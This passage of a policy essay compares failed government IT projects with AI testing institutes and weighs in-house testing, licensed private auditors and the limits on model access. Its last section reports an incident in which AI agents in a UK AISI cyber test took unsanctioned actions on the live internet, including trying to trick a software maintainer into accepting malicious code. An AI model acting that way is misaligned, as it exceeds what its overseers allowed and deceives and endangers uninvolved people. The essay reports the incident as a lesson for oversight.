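| £12.7 billion | National Audit Office, 2008 | Central costs of £9.1 billion and local costs of £3.6 billion |
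| £11.4 billion | National Audit Office, 2011 | Central and local costs to 2015–16, for fewer systems. It assumes a £500 million saving that CSC had not agreed to, and omits a £391 million extension of the network contract |
| £9.8 billion | Department of Health estimate, reported by the Public Accounts Committee in 2013 | Excludes the future costs of Lorenzo and of the Fujitsu dispute |
| £20 billion | A health minister, reported in the press in 2006 | All NHS spending on IT over ten years, according to the agency |

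The programme's estimated total cost did not rise much, and later fell, but the auditors complained in 2011 that the department was getting steadily less for its money. The department replied that more than half of England's trusts had received a system and that suppliers were paid only after a trust had confirmed that it worked. This is a fair defence of the payment terms but a weak defence of the programme, because few hospitals had a system and those systems still lacked a great deal.

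The benefits were also slow to appear. In 2013 the department estimated the benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, about half of what it had spent by then. It forecast £10.7 billion in total. For three of the programmes, including care records in London and the South, 98% of the expected benefits were still to come.

### The dismantling

From late 2009 the department planned to connect many of the trusts' existing systems instead of replacing them all, as it had first intended. In August 2011 the Public Accounts Committee said the attempt to create a single system for the whole NHS was unworkable, and in September the government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

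Dismantling the programme meant splitting it into separate projects, each with its own management. The suppliers' contracts continued, as did payments under them. The government's announcement, *Dismantling the NHS National Programme for IT*, attributes about two thirds of the £6.4 billion spent to the successful national services. The auditors' figures suggest a smaller share. National systems and the local cost of running them made up about 45% of spending to March 2011, or 58% if all central management costs are included.

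### Why some parts worked

The N3 network, the Spine and digital imaging all outlived the programme. BT had connected 18,000 sites to N3 by January 2007, two months early. The Spine went live on time in June 2004, although some later features were up to ten months late. Every hospital trust had digital imaging by 2008, and the department said the share of X-rays reported on within 48 hours rose from 40% to 75%.

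The choice of supplier does not explain these successes, because BT built both the network and the Spine while struggling with London's hospitals. Neither central buying nor quick contracts can have been enough to make a project fail, since the department bought the network and the Spine the same way, and in the same year, as the care records systems.

In 2006 the auditors gave some of the credit to close supervision. BT fell behind on N3 at first and agreed to pay £4.5 million in compensation. After pressure from the agency, it doubled the rate at which it connected GPs. When the Spine proved unreliable, BT and the agency commissioned a joint review, and BT brought in new management and more experienced staff. But the agency also audited BT's work in London and put CSC through two recovery plans, with much less success. Supervision seems to have helped most where the supplier already had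 a workable product.

Another possibility is that established technology was easier to deliver than new software. RiO, a largely standard product, reached all 37 London mental health and community bodies due to get it, while Lorenzo reached very few hospitals. The Spine does not fit this explanation, because no other country was attempting anything similar on that scale. Millennium does not fit well either. It was an established product, but in late 2009 the version for London's hospitals had 84 defects against a limit of 30.

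A better explanation is how much people had to change the way they worked before a system was useful. The network and the Spine worked mostly in the background, whereas a hospital had to reorganise its daily work around a new records system. The booking service supports this. Its software arrived on time, but it relied on GPs changing how they referred patients, and in 2011 it handled only about 52% of first outpatient referrals, against the 90% originally expected. An AI testing institute is closer to the network, because it can complete a test without thousands of people changing how they work, though it still needs a few developers to cooperate.

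Digital imaging is harder to explain this way, since it had to be installed in one hospital at a time and changed how staff worked. But it did one well-defined job, and the department expected the savings to cover the hospitals' costs in full, while it expected local savings from the care records contracts to cover less than half.

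## The case for doing the testing inside government

The argument for in-house testing starts with a diagnosis of why projects like HealthCare.gov go wrong. Its best-known advocate is Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who helped found the US Digital Service. Her book *Recoding America* (2023) describes a government that separates policy from technical work, so senior officials decide what should happen and technical staff have little say. Her testimony to a Senate committee, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), applied the same diagnosis to AI.

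### Pahlka's diagnosis

In Pahlka's account, the trouble began when leaders of both US parties mistook the digital revolution for a change of tools. Because tools can be bought, these leaders "saw digital as a problem of purchasing" and wrote elaborate rules for buying software instead of hiring people who understood it. Pahlka notes that the rules are as mysterious to an outsider as the inner workings of an AI model. Government can clearly become expert in a difficult subject, but on this view it became expert in purchasing when it needed expertise in software.

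In one of her examples, Jez Humble, a technologist at the federal digital team 18F, tried to buy cloud computing. Cloud customers pay for what they use, so they don't have to predict how much they will need, but the contracting officer could not invite bids without a fixed quantity. After two hours, the officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got cloud services, but on worse terms than a company would have had.

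A case from *Recoding America* shows what can go wrong when government separates policy from technical work. In 1996 Congress told the White House budget office to issue general guidance on making software systems work together. One component served as an example of how to do this. As the guidance passed down through the government, cautious officials turned the example into a recommendation and then a requirement. Years later, that component was breaking the software for new GPS satellites, which was already billions of dollars over budget. Nobody could get approval to remove the component, because people at every level believed the law required it.

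Pahlka recommends a small permanent team inside government that understands the product, tells contractors what to do and stays on after the first release. She contrasts this with the usual "abdication of responsibility to vendors". HealthCare.gov fits her diagnosis well in some respects. CMS put its policy and technical staff in separate divisions, and left most of its technical division out of the project until two months before the launch.

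Pahlka's argument is about public services and applies less directly to an AI testing institute. She told the senators that AI safety experts were better placed to discuss limits on AI. She also lists heavy reliance on independent verification, in which an outsider checks a contractor's work, as one sign of a badly run project. An institute that tests a company's model does something similar, and it cannot direct the company's engineers.

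### From bad buying to in-house testing

The people who set up UK AISI were more worried about developers testing themselves. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned of "AI companies marking their own homework". It also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right. The taskforce replied that he had to be wrong if society was to cope with the technology.

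The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated the homework line when he announced the institute a month later. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, added that Britain could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, so it should build the ability to evaluate models first. Together with Pahlka's diagnosis, this gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

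1. Large government IT projects failed because officials could not judge what they were buying.
2. An AI evaluation is harder to judge than a website.
3. Some evaluations need classified knowledge.
4. The state therefore needs its own testers.

Pahlka makes the claim about past failures, and two cases cannot establish it. The claim that evaluations are harder to judge is easier to defend. Everyone could see HealthCare.gov's outages, but a bad evaluation can look like a good one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives some of the reasons in its 2026 proposal for expanding the American centre. A model's score depends on the software that testers build around it, so they have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its full ability. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved the problem, or failed only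 because the question was flawed. If a contractor skips this work and wrongly reports that a model is harmless, the mistake may stay hidden until somebody misuses the model.

The need for classified knowledge is the most distinctive part of the argument. Sunak said that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a weapon, testers may need to know which steps have defeated real weapons programmes, and states keep much of that secret. IFP also wants the centre to use classified information to study how other countries deploy AI. It says, for example, that no one in government has the resources to find out whether the AI systems already running on classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

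Only some of the work is secret, though. The American centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, and governments routinely give contractors security clearances. Secrecy is a good reason to keep some tests under tight state control, but it doesn't follow that civil servants must run all, or even most, of them.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, makes the case for state capability in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), which compares AI to the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Early laws to protect child workers achieved little "because the state lacked the capability to enforce them", and in 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The comparison supports legal powers as much as expertise, because the 1833 inspectors had a right to enter the mills, while UK AISI needs an invitation from AI companies.

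Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that government must keep the expertise to understand the risks "for itself". Narayan has also called frontier AI a question of "democratic power", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes a similar worry about the United States, that a government without experienced staff is more exposed to the influence of the companies it deals with because it cannot oversee them or weigh up the alternatives.

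A government tester can also say things that a company has little reason to publicise. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, late November 2026) reported UK AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

### A strong version and a weak version

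The conclusion that the state needs its own testers has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, government staff design and run the main tests of frontier models. In the weak version, the government employs enough testers to be an informed buyer, and leaves most of the testing to others. UK AISI is close to the strong version, although it has worked with outside groups from the start.

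Most of the evidence from IT projects supports only the weak version of the case. England's Department of Health did not need to write hospital software to know what it was paying for each system. CMS could have left the coding to CGI Federal if it had settled its requirements and supervised the work. The teams Pahlka prefers almost always use contractors too. On AI, she says government mainly needs people who can use models, and much less often people who can build them.

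The worry about companies marking their own homework is also a reason to make testers independent of developers, but not necessarily part of government. A private non-profit can be independent too. One of the taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so these developers were willing to let in a private tester before the British institute existed.

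Even IFP, which wants a much larger American centre, concedes much to the weak version. It says that people outside government can do much of the work on detecting backdoors (hidden flaws that let someone control a model) and on resistance to attack, and that industry already excels at measuring general capabilities. IFP still wants the government to run some of those general tests and review others, partly as an independent check.

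Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's departing chief scientist, draws a similar distinction in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He writes that some of the institute's work is good because it happens within government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation "full of talented people". Only the first kind supports the strong version of the case. His examples of it include advising on the wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. That work required technical experts close to ministers, but not necessarily a government laboratory that runs the main tests.

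The strong version would be supported by evidence that government testers find things that private testers with similar money and access would miss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call UK AISI highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. These results are good evidence that a government team can do the work, but they don't show whether a private team could have done it equally well.

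A tester can also lose access to models because it is part of a government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The Star reports that even when the institute has a model, its researchers receive no information about how the developer trained it.

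A better argument for the strong version is that people who never run tests will probably lose the ability to judge them. The methods change quickly, and a tester who has watched a model cheat knows what to look for in somebody else's results. If that's right, even an informed buyer has to run a fair number of tests itself, so the two versions differ less in practice than they seem to. But to keep its ability to judge tests, the government only has to run some serious ones, which could include repeating a sample of a private tester's work.

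### Can a state that buys badly build well?

The best objection to in-house testing is that a government without the capacity to buy technology well may also struggle to build its own tests. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* unintentionally supports this objection. It says that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security, but that the government is "structurally unable" to meet this and its other AI needs because of low pay, slow hiring and awkward procurement rules. The think tank wants to reform those rules, but until that happens, an agency that hires its own testers will still face most of these problems.

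Keeping work inside government helps only if the people there can do it. For example, CMS kept the crucial job of systems integrator for HealthCare.gov in-house and did it badly.

Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends hiring more technical talent into government, partly so that agencies can test AI systems independently and buy them without overpaying. It also recommends developing private or non-US alternatives to key government functions in case the federal government becomes largely ineffective. These recommendations are compatible, since a country can build up its own testers while making sure that others could take over.

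Defenders of in-house testing can reply that creating a small expert team is much easier than reforming a department. The history of HealthCare.gov also supports their case. A small team of government experts built the simpler first version of the site, and a small group of outsiders later helped rescue the full one.

Britain has tried this approach with AI. According to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the Frontier AI Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had a ring-fenced budget and fast-tracked approval from ministers during the pandemic. The AI team was under the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of its department. Even so, it grew from one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By then it had also tested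 a model before release and published Inspect. Irving adds that a team that gets results with unusual freedoms tends to receive more of them.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a weak state cannot build such a team, but it gives less reason to expect that states will often succeed. The British team reported jointly to the prime minister, and its director had come from the prime minister's private office. The American centre, announced at about the same time, is still tiny and has no permanent leader.

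The reply also supports the weak version of the case more than the strong one. Thirty good testers can probably judge other people's evaluations, but running the main tests on every important model takes a much bigger organisation. UK AISI now has about 250 staff, and IFP estimates that a fully equipped American centre would need at least $84 million a year. The larger an institute grows, the more it has to hire, buy and manage like the departments whose record its supporters want it to avoid repeating.

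## The case for government to oversee private testers

If a large public institute is likely to inherit the weaknesses of other government departments, one answer is to limit the government's role. The government would decide what testing has to achieve and who is fit to do it, and private auditors would run the tests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, set out an influential version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

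Governments find it hard to compete with AI companies for engineers. Hadfield and Clark add that even if a government hired good engineers, it would give them little reason or freedom to invent new ways of testing. A market would let investors back several approaches at once. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects such a market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from the testing institutes. But recruits from the institutes would not increase the total number of testers. Public employees can also build new testing tools, as UK AISI did with its Inspect software.

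Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that legislatures are slow by design, so rules written into law will lag behind the technology, whereas private specialists can update their methods as models change. This is a good argument against putting detailed tests into law, but a weaker one against a public testing institute, which can also change its methods without new legislation.

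The political argument is harder to answer, because neither money nor skill protects a government team from pressure by its own ministers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It concludes that Congress should have agencies oversee private testers rather than rely on the agencies themselves for neutral technical judgements. But politicians could also put pressure on agencies that oversee testers.

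### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Every developer has to buy the services of one, but can choose which, and can switch. Hadfield and Clark show how this might work for the risk that models help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming organisations, and a date by which developers must have a contract with one.
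2. It appoints a group of experts to judge the applicants against a general principle. An applicant's work has to justify high confidence that a model won't help non-state groups make dangerous toxins, even under skilled attack.
3. The licensed organisations compete for developers' business.
4. The experts keep checking the organisations' methods and performance, and add more specific requirements as the science improves.
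5. If an organisation's work falls short, the government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

The licence is meant to stop competition from lowering standards. If every licensed organisation achieves the required result, developers can only choose between them on price and efficiency. In practice, a developer might look for the one least likely to find a problem. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators could help developers cheat. To prevent this, they rely on government monitoring and on competitors, who would have a reason to expose lax work.

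An auditor could also hold licences in several countries. Each country would license the auditors whose methods it trusted, and a developer could choose one licensed in all its main markets. Smaller countries could use expertise they couldn't afford to build, and developers would face fewer duplicate tests.

### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, an American non-profit that takes no corporate donations, promotes a similar design based on independent verification organisations (IVOs). It first proposed a voluntary scheme in which a company that passed would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. By June 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* called for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Fathom still preferred a voluntary scheme for more ordinary harms to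 people and property.

Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defended independent checks in an article that August. They point out that the public learned of hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models only because the companies disclosed them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). By the time the article appeared, Connecticut had authorised a voluntary pilot and Virginia had ordered a study.

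The most detailed version is a July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. King supports the bill but notes that a company could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the rule because it had little revenue.

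The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department at the same time. The following steps would then apply:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will fix any problems.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

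This would avoid one of the failures at HealthCare.gov, where only technical staff saw the independent testers' reports. But an official who receives a warning also needs the power to act on it. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. For less urgent problems, the bill leaves it to the under secretary to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Fathom welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

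An IVO could lose its licence for misleading the government about its methods, for losing its independence or for using methods that technology had made obsolete. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Hadfield and Clark list protection from liability among the weaknesses of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill at least adds the government oversight that those agencies lacked, but the scheme would depend heavily on the quality of that oversight.

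The bill was still before a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

### The clearinghouse

Under both these designs, the developer pays the auditor and can replace it. Under the Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 proposal, developers that opted in would instead pay a fee towards a system of third-party auditors, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them to developers.

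Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. In the example below, the fee, the accreditation and the neutral assignment come from the proposal, and the other details are illustrative.

1. The developer has already opted in and paid its fee. It tells the clearinghouse that the model will be ready for testing in eight weeks.
2. The clearinghouse looks for accredited auditors with expertise in biology. It finds four, rules out one that recently did consulting work for the developer, and assigns one of the others.
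3. The auditor tests the model and its safeguards, and finds that a patient attacker can get instructions for a dangerous step. The clearinghouse pays it the same amount as it would have for a clean result.
4. The developer strengthens the safeguards and the auditor tests them again.
5. A year later, another tester discovers that the auditor gave the model too little computing power and missed a more serious ability. The clearinghouse investigates, and could withdraw the auditor's accreditation or stop assigning it work.

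The auditor in this example has no reason to please the developer, because the clearinghouse assigns its next job. This is the design's main advantage over the other two. Its main disadvantage is that participation is voluntary, so the developers most in need of an audit may stay out. Assignment also gives officials a new way to interfere, for example by sending a favoured company a lenient auditor.

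| Design | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Who accredits | After a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The government | The government can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, which retains the IVO | The developer, from a licensed list | The under secretary | The under secretary must revoke the licence on certain grounds |
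| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Probably loss of accreditation or future work |

A pooled fund could also separate paying for a test from choosing the tester, without a federal clearinghouse. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, with its own eligibility rules for assessors. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran.

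The Federation overstates its case when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select, given the work of UK AISI and the American centre, but it is right about much of the private market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deadline follows a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Because the companies will hire the auditors themselves, the agreement doesn't address the Federation's main complaint.

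### What an auditor would examine

The Federation cites *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) as evidence of growing support among researchers for independent testing. The paper uses "auditing" to mean more than running evaluations. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security against confidential information, and would also examine how the company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions. A model can cause harm before its release, so testing only the public version may miss the problem.

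The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
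- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Even a very good private auditor would have to take some things on trust for now. Better access would help, but access depends more on the law or the developer's consent than on whether the tester is public or private. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO much more access than UK AISI can demand today, and Congress could give a government tester the same rights.

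Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer may alter a model or its safeguards within weeks of an audit, so they recommend combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. They propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, all to protect auditors' independence. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

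Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that already test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from a larger market for testing. But many of the proposals would make auditors' work harder, so this is no reason to dismiss them. The state of the science is a more serious problem. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the methods and the evaluators' independence.

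### Who would supervise the auditors?

The main objection to all three designs is that a government without enough experts to test models may not have enough to judge the testers either. That job could be demanding. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to find every part of an IVO's plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level before licensing it, and would also have to notice when new technology had made its methods obsolete.

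The bill also gives the new office few resources. It authorises no dedicated funding or special hiring powers, yet requires the main regulations within 180 days, according to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An earlier draft would have given the licensing job to the director of the American testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It also authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. King, who prefers to keep the centre out of regulation, still wants Congress to invest heavily in it so that it can supply trusted testing methods.

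Hadfield and Clark concede that the government would need more in-house expertise to oversee private regulators, but they argue that a few experts can supervise many testers. The government would watch five or ten private regulators instead of regulating perhaps 1,000 companies in a field. This argument is strong when applied to AI in hiring or banking. It is much weaker for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced ones and there might be as many auditors to supervise as developers. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that a field with two or three developers may be too small to support real competition between regulators.

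Their approach also works best when the government can measure results. It can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and act against the regulator with the worst record. It can't do this for biological attacks, because they are so rare that a careless auditor's record would probably look as clean as a careful one's. The supervisor therefore has to judge the quality of the tests, and needs staff who understand them.

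The government needs fewer staff to check a sample of private audits than to do every audit itself. Suppose six developers each need five audits a year, and each audit takes ten people one month. The private auditors would need the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, while a government that repeated one audit in five would need five. It could also borrow outside specialists, as the FRONTIER Act allows through expert panels. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI agents may greatly increase what small teams can do, though they would help a government's own testers just as much.

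A government supervisor needs fewer experts if it repeats only a few audits a year, but it still needs specialists in each major risk, because a good biologist may be unable to tell whether a cyber test is any good. It also needs secure computers and access to the models.

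## The case that IT projects are the wrong comparison

The third view is that IT projects are a poor guide to testing institutes. A government that tests AI models, or supervises the people who do, needs specialists, secure computers and access to the models. HealthCare.gov and the NHS programme needed far more. On this view, an institute is a research team, and its real limits are that developers can refuse to share their models and that it has no legal power to make them share or to act on what it finds.

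No author seems to have made this whole argument in one place, but several have made parts of it. Ilott and Leung called UK AISI a "start-up in government" and described testing as a science that is still unsettled. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a think-tank paper, argues against making the institute a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. These sources discuss AI policy, so the comparison with IT has to draw on the audits of the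 two projects.

### How the two kinds of work differ

| | HealthCare.gov | NHS National Programme for IT | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 111 technical staff at CMS by August 2013, plus suppliers under about 60 contracts | A central agency, four regional suppliers and local staff in NHS trusts | About 250, of whom somewhat more than 100 are technical |
| Users | 250,000 at once on the first day | Staff in hospitals, clinics and GP practices across England | A few developers, some officials, and other testers who use its software |
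| Deadline | 1 October 2013 | A record for every patient by 2010 | Each model's release date, which the developer chooses |
| Systems to connect | Three main systems, with links to federal agencies, states and insurers | A national network, a central data service and local systems in five regions | A model, testing software and sometimes a practice network |
| Freedom to start small | Little, because the law required a marketplace in every state | Some, but ministers chose a national programme | A lot, since it can begin with one model or one risk |
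| First sign of failure | Outages within two hours | Missed installation dates | Possibly none |

The difference in staff is smaller than it looks, since by the launch CMS had about as many technical people working on HealthCare.gov as UK AISI has now. HealthCare.gov was harder to manage largely because so many companies were building parts of it, a problem that an institute avoids if it does most of its own testing.

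Deadlines also differ less than they seem to. A developer's release date can be as firm as a website's launch date, and a new one comes every few months. A US executive order of June 2026 sought voluntary agreements to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before it goes to organisations outside government, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026). But running out of time does less immediate damage to a tester than to a website. An institute can report the tests it has finished and continue testing after the release, although by then people may already be using the model to do harm.

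The clearest advantage testing institutes have over IT projects is that they can start small. The AI Security Institute published its first test results in May 2024. A technical team of just over 30 people produced them, and they covered models already available to the public, so the team didn't need early access. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. If a test worked badly, staff could rewrite it without disrupting a hospital. England's Department of Health, by contrast, signed ten-year contracts for unfinished software.

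But governments don't have to begin an IT project with a national system, and HealthCare.gov itself had a simpler first version. So part of the difference comes from how officials chose to run these projects, and an institute's managers could make the same mistake by expanding too fast.

### Failures that nobody notices

The comparison in the last row of the table is too favorable to institutes. HealthCare.gov's outages led to new leadership within three weeks, and the repair team could measure its progress by response times and error rates. A weak evaluation gives no such signal, because a report that misses a dangerous ability looks much the same as a report on a model that doesn't have it.

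If a model's safeguards fail at random on one attempt in 1,000, a tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure. With 5,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. A criminal who can automate 10,000 attempts is almost certain to get through. Real attacks are less regular than this because attackers learn from each failed attempt, which makes a short, unimaginative test even more misleading.

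An institute's false alarms are easier to catch than the dangers it misses. If it wrongly reports that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer has a strong incentive to rerun the test and complain. Nobody has the same incentive to challenge a wrong report that the model is harmless, because the developer is pleased with it and the institute believes it has done its job. An institute could therefore do poor work for years and keep a good reputation.

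Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a weak test. The Star reports that UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish some findings, such as a working method for getting anthrax recipes out of a chatbot.

The institute has some protection against its own mistakes. It combines several methods because, as Ilott and Leung explain, no single test is enough. By late 2024 it had also released dozens of its evaluations and run several joint tests with the US government, so a second team may well catch what the first one missed. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use UK AISI's Inspect software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it could mislead all of them at once.

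UK AISI also refuses to certify any model as safe, which should discourage people from reading too much into its results, but a minister or developer can still take the absence of a warning as good news.

### Access depends on other people's consent

Good evidence supports the claim that access is the main limit. UK AISI can work quickly once it has a model. The Star reports that in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing may have taken longer, since the institute could have had the model before the announcement. Its staff had also already spent thousands of hours building the evaluations. That is still fast compared with the new records system for English hospitals, many of which waited years for a first version.

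UK AISI's testers have access to leading models, but developers don't tell them how those models were trained. The testers therefore have to work out from a model's behaviour some things its developer may already know, such as whether its training included problems similar to those in the test.

Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK*, reported on 25 September that the American government was involved in Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. The decision had first looked like the company's own. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before sharing them with the British institute. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, and justified its claim to go first "because they're American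 companies".

Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It said that Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so developers' willingness to share clearly varied, though it may not have been the deciding factor. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

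The White House soon reversed course. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the British government early access. A day later Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister said Britain had spent weeks in talks with developers and the US government to keep its access, including talks at a gathering of AI companies hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

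The widely quoted figure of 17 days without access is probably too low for Anthropic's models. It matches the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal, but Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The interruption was still short, but the institute's staff had no technical way to end it. This strongly supports the view that access limits an institute more than its ability to run projects does.

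In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new American testing agreements as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. A government may want more testing at home without wanting more abroad. If US agencies used a full 30 days before Britain's turn, a developer would have to delay its release or leave UK AISI little time to test the model first.

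Legal power would solve only part of this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. But it also points out that companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would put pressure on a developer that preferred not to cooperate but would be much less effective if the developer's own government had told it to wait.

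The committee's other complaint is that UK AISI cannot make a developer act on poor test results. If the institute thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and the company disagrees, the company decides. On HealthCare.gov, CMS had the authority to delay the launch, though its leaders never formally discussed doing so. The Tony Blair Institute's worry about turning UK AISI into a regulator is reasonable, because developers give a trusted partner things that are awkward to demand by law, such as versions of a model with the cyber filters switched off. But that is no reason to leave nobody with the power to stop a release, because another body could hold that power and use UK AISI's results as evidence.

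### A research team can cause accidents too

Describing an institute as a research team can understate the risks of its work. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes how AI agents in one of its cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. They included an attempt to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, contacted those affected, and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and an audit of past tests for similar behaviour it had missed.

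The institute found no resulting harm, but it admits that the margin was narrow in several cases. If the malicious code had got into widely used software, it could have harmed people with no connection to UK AISI. The small number of users in the table therefore understates how many people an institute can affect. The institute will also need network controls and constant monitoring. Building, connecting and running these is ordinary IT work, and there will probably be more of it as the models become more capable.

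One of the causes also resembles a mistake made on HealthCare.gov. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. QSSI sized the website's identity system on an assumption that nobody corrected in time.

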